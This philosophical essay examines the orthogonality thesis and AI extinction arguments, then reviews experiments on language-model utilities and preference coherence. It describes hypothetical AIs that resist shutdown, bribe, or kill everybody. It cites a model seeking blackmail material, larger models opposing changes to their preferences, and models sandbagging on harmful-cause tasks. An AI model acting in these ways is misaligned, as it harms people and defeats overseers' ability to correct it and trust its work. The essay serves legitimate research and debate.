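People often use the orthogonality thesis as a premise in an argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument runs as follows, with the two senses marked.

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
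2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

General intelligence is the kind people have, and it includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a goal that somebody has supplied. Müller and Cannon trace the instrumental sense to decision theory, in which an agent maximises a utility function and hardly ever revises it. They think both premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Replying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because Premise 2 would then cover only some of a superintelligence's abilities, and the others might lead it to change its goals.

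The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both premises, so they try each sense in turn. If it means general intelligence, they see no reason why a superintelligence wouldn't reconsider its goals, as people do. Someone who grew up counting grains of sand could think about it and stop. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they argue that a machine that can think about all this could also wonder whether winning at Go matters. They list fourteen thoughts that such a machine might have, and find it arbitrary that the risk argument seems to allow the four about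 bribery, survival, domination and killing everybody but not the other ten, which include "Some goals are better than others".

They also read more into the orthogonality thesis than Bostrom put there. In explaining it, they write that intelligent agents can have many different goals, "and any goal is as good as any other", but Bostrom claims only that agents could have those goals. Later they suggest that defenders could save the risk argument by adding relativism, the view that nobody can say one goal is better than another, and they complain that defenders have neither stated nor justified this assumption. If the argument did need relativism, it would depend on the thesis about reason.

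### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he considers four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence by definition can do any thinking that people can. He rules out the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He says that how often a superintelligence would reflect is an open question and may depend on its design.

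He mainly argues that the machine would usually reflect on its goals without revising them, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses the pill. A machine that wants only paperclips would judge any new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips it would lead to. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy paperclips unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

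Häggström also answers the complaint about arbitrary lines. A superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing everybody has negative utility without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Killing everybody has no negative utility in that sense if the number of wins stays the same, so an intelligent program won't believe that it does.

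This answer doesn't address Müller and Cannon's question, which was not about how many games the program would win. Häggström raises this objection himself and considers other meanings, such as that killing everybody would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. He thinks the program could well accept this and ask why it should care. But if there are objective truths about what is worth doing, some intelligent agents may be unable to respond that way.

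Häggström makes a similar concession about a question from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why the machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström had replied that such a machine's real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier, so paperclips were never its final goal. He now admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible.

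His defence would mostly fail, he says, if three things were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, which reduces the risk from AI without removing it. He also rejects the suggestion that people who doubt objective morality must stop arguing about ethics. He doubts it himself and discusses ethical positions almost daily.

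### From an irrational end to a change of ends

Someone who thinks that some ends are irrational, and infers that a very capable system would drop them, needs three links.

1. Some ends are irrational in themselves.
2. The abilities that make a system powerful include the ability to see that these ends are irrational.
3. Seeing this moves the system to give them up.

The Tall Order has almost the same structure, but it concerns morality rather than rationality. An end can be irrational without being immoral, since a man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays may harm nobody else. Someone might also think that cruelty is wrong but not irrational.

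| | Some ends are irrational | A very capable system would see this | Seeing it would change the system's ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon | Seem to assume so | Yes, if its intelligence is general | Expect so |
| Häggström | Doubts that there are objective moral truths | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Bostrom | Takes no position | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Moral realists who reject orthogonality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

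Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. In online forums, some of them argue for all three links at once. They say a fully rational person would see that agony is as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day. A machine vastly cleverer than any human would see this too, along with the fact that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and it would act accordingly. They add that a machine capable of conquering the world would have to know mathematics, so it would be strange if moral truths were the only ones it didn't know. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about values.

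A machine has to correct mistakes in arithmetic to become powerful, because they would make its bridges collapse and its factories run out of wire. But a false belief that paperclips are supremely valuable needn't reduce the number it makes, so the comparison with arithmetic is of limited help. A moral realist can therefore accept that some ends are irrational and deny that every powerful machine would find out. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of values, but terrible values can be consistent. Other realists reply that reasoning also reveals truths that people couldn't derive from what they already believed. Perhaps it does, but they still have to explain why a machine couldn't be brilliant at engineering and strategy without that kind of insight.

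Some people try to close this gap by arguing that a machine would have to learn morality to predict what we will do, but it would only have to learn what we believe about morality. An atheist who supplies food to a monastery can know exactly when the monks fast without thinking that anyone should fast.

The comparison with mathematics gives even less support to the claim that insight would change the machine's ends. Learning a theorem changes what a machine believes, but it isn't obvious why learning that paperclips are worthless would change what it wants. *Against Coercion* claims that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would adopt objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the paper also observes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which suggests that an agent can know what is right and not do it. One could deny that such a machine is a genuine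 moral agent, but it might be just as powerful.

Müller and Cannon have better evidence here, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. But people start with many desires, including sympathy, curiosity and a wish to be respected. When a man stops counting sand, it is hard to tell whether he saw that counting was worthless or began to miss his friends. His example also can't show that every possible intelligent agent would stop.

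Even if all three links hold, the result depends on which ends are irrational. If the only irrational end is indifference to Tuesdays, a machine can still turn everything into paperclips. If rationality requires maximizing pleasure, people may not survive. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered a superintelligence that converts all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and letting the machine convert the other galaxies.

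### Which versions need the thesis about reason

The most modest version of the orthogonality thesis doesn't need ends to be beyond rational assessment. It claims only that a very capable agent with a given strange goal could exist. Suppose it is irrational to want mud above everything else. A machine with that goal could still be very good at getting mud. To refute the modest version by arguing that some ends are irrational, a critic would also have to show that no machine that capable could fail to notice the irrationality, or notice it and carry on.

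The thesis about reason doesn't establish the modest version either. If no end is irrational in itself, no machine can discover that its own end is irrational. But some goals might be incompatible with great intelligence for other reasons. For example, perhaps nothing can learn to plan well without also coming to enjoy company.

Yudkowsky's claim that an agent who wants paperclips can be as capable as one who makes them for pay is easier to challenge. It would fail if every clever machine lost interest in paperclips on seeing that they were worthless, because an agent could then keep wanting them only if it couldn't see this, and that blind spot would make it less capable. The claim would survive if some efficient design could recognise that paperclips are worthless and still want them. It therefore doesn't need ends to be beyond rational assessment, though it would be safer if they were.

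The claim that intelligent agents would generally keep their goals is about most agents, so a single agent that keeps its goals isn't enough to support it. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines tracing how an agent revises its goals and asking where they could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle almost anywhere. The Tall Order implies a single stopping point, and a moderate number is also possible. If some ends are irrational, that reduces the number of stopping points only if agents can recognise the irrationality and give up those ends as a result. Even if no end is irrational, agents could drift from one goal to another for no reason, as people lose interest in collecting stamps.

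Step 5 of the inference, that greater intelligence gives an agent no reason to change its ends, does need something close to the thesis about reason. If an end is irrational, an agent that has it presumably has a reason to give it up, and greater intelligence might reveal that reason. Even with the thesis about reason, step 5 has exceptions, because the machine offered a mountain of paperclips has an excellent reason to change its goal. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't need step 5, because an agent can have a reason to change its goal and never act on it.

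### Possible goals and likely goals

Critics in online forums complain that defenders of the orthogonality thesis sometimes conflate three claims: that intelligent machines with terrible goals are possible, that there is a substantial chance of building one, and, most strongly, that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. The name adds to the confusion because "orthogonal" is easy to read as "uncorrelated". A surgeon could faint at the sight of blood, but it doesn't follow that surgeons do so as often as everyone else.

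Developers choose training methods to produce systems that customers will pay for and that won't kill anyone, so an AI's goals aren't a random draw from all possible goals. If they were, nearly every draw would be useless or fatal to us, which is why the strongest claim makes disaster look almost certain. Developers may still fail, but we can't infer how often from a proof that some machine could want only mud.

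Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the orthogonality thesis more cautiously, as the claim that a system's skill at choosing means doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal. Tarsney's outline of the argument for catastrophic risk adds a separate premise, that it is hard to give an AI the values we want, or at least to be confident before releasing it that we have succeeded. These premises suggest only that we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new system lacks a tendency that most goals would encourage, such as seeking power. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it is unclear how hard it will be to give AI the right values.

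To define what most goals would encourage, Tarsney imagines in the same paper that a utility function is chosen at random, with swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaving the function's probability unchanged. An agent is then as likely to rank mud above a child's recovery as the other way round. The calculation represents complete ignorance of the agent's goals and is not a forecast. Someone who knows that a hospital ordered the machine, and has watched it work for a year, knows something about its goals.

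Even stated this cautiously, the thesis is useful because it removes one reason for confidence, the idea that a clever machine must have good goals. Other reasons may remain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who observe that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally, but a weaker reason to expect the machine to do what it understands to be right.

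### Whether intelligence needs human values

Heylighen objects that real intelligent systems need values to decide what to ignore, which is a more ambitious claim than one about likelihood. He says that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, so that a bitter taste is both a dislike and a prediction of illness. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every obstacle to its plans, from termites to meteorites. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, it would have to consider rust, and if it then replaced metal with concrete, it would have to consider concrete rot. He concludes that forcing a system to maximise one goal would make it less intelligent, even at reaching that goal.

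If he is right, Yudkowsky is wrong to think that an agent who wants only paperclips could be as capable as any other. But such an agent can ignore meteorites because they rarely hit factories, which is a fact about the world and not a moral value. Insurance companies rank such dangers all the time. People with narrow goals also manage without considering everything. Some burglars, for example, succeed without listing every way a burglary could go wrong.

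Heylighen would answer that language models learn human decency along with a sense of what is relevant. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly say that it is wrong. But human writing also includes crime novels and military histories, and a model that predicts a fictional murderer's next move has to treat some very indecent acts as plausible. Heylighen gives the example of a model that tries to save its user from dismissal by looking for material to blackmail the boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with further training. That is plausible, but then the further training prevents the blackmail, rather than the model's knowledge of what is relevant.

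His account also doesn't support the claim that some ends are irrational. On his view, models have decent values because most authors do. If most authors had admired cruelty, the models would presumably have learned to admire it too, and that value would have directed their attention just as well.

### What experiments on trained models add

A language model has no table of utilities that an engineer can read, but researchers can ask it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked most questions ten times and put the options in both orders, because an undecided model often just picks the same letter. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that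 the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If curing a child has an average utility of 1 and receiving a parrot has 0, and both variances are 0.25, the model chooses the cure about 92 per cent of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle of preferences, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. The models that did best on a broad test of knowledge also had the utilities most similar to one another. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences were reversed, which fits the claim that intelligent agents tend to keep their goals. However, the models were only answering questions about such futures.

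A critic of the orthogonality thesis might hope that the models are converging on the right values because they are becoming more intelligent. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because developers train them on much the same text. If so, the models' agreement is not independent evidence that their values are right. The same method also indicated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and few people would accept that as evidence of what those lives are worth.

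In another experiment, the researchers retrained a small model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, while keeping its internal processing close to the original. This is some evidence that trainers can change a model's preferences without changing its other abilities much. However, the new preferences were ordinary human ones, so the experiment doesn't establish that trainers could give a model a love of mud in the same way.

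*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) later found less coherence. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model is coherent, making an outcome more attractive should never make the model choose it less often over the same alternative.

| Model | Coherent cases without reasoning | Coherent cases with reasoning |
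|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model was more coherent when given time to reason, but the largest was less coherent than the middle-sized one. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. It also depends on a view about ends, because Ajayi and colleagues used another AI model to check which versions were more attractive. A model with different preferences could fail while being consistent by its own standards. The researchers partly guard against this by also asking the models to compare the versions directly.

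A model's preferences also vary with the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, with each question asked either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that would give up ten of one thing for one of another might give up about 25, or only four, when writing something else. It is hard to say which of these rates would belong to the model's final goals, if it has any.

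Stated preferences also don't reliably predict behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain outcomes, and found that the inferred preferences described later actions substantially better than stated ones did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work in which different models stated nearly identical values, agreeing much more than people do, but often behaved quite differently from what they had said. So the convergence may partly be in what models say they value.

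Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted further choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Work for a highly ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could do better, since work written after a plain instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. A utility function can therefore describe a model's answers well without describing anything the model works towards.

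When success would fund something harmful, though, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for no stated cause. The models sometimes refused these tasks outright, but Zhou and Ackerman left refusals out of the comparison. They liken the result to sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can.

This may fit the three links' prediction that a machine stops serving an end once it sees that the end is bad, but training a model to avoid certain topics could have the same effect whether or not the topics are bad. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and a developer with other aims could presumably train a model to write worse appeals for children's hospitals. To find out whether a cause is bad, someone has to examine the cause itself rather than the quality of the model's work.
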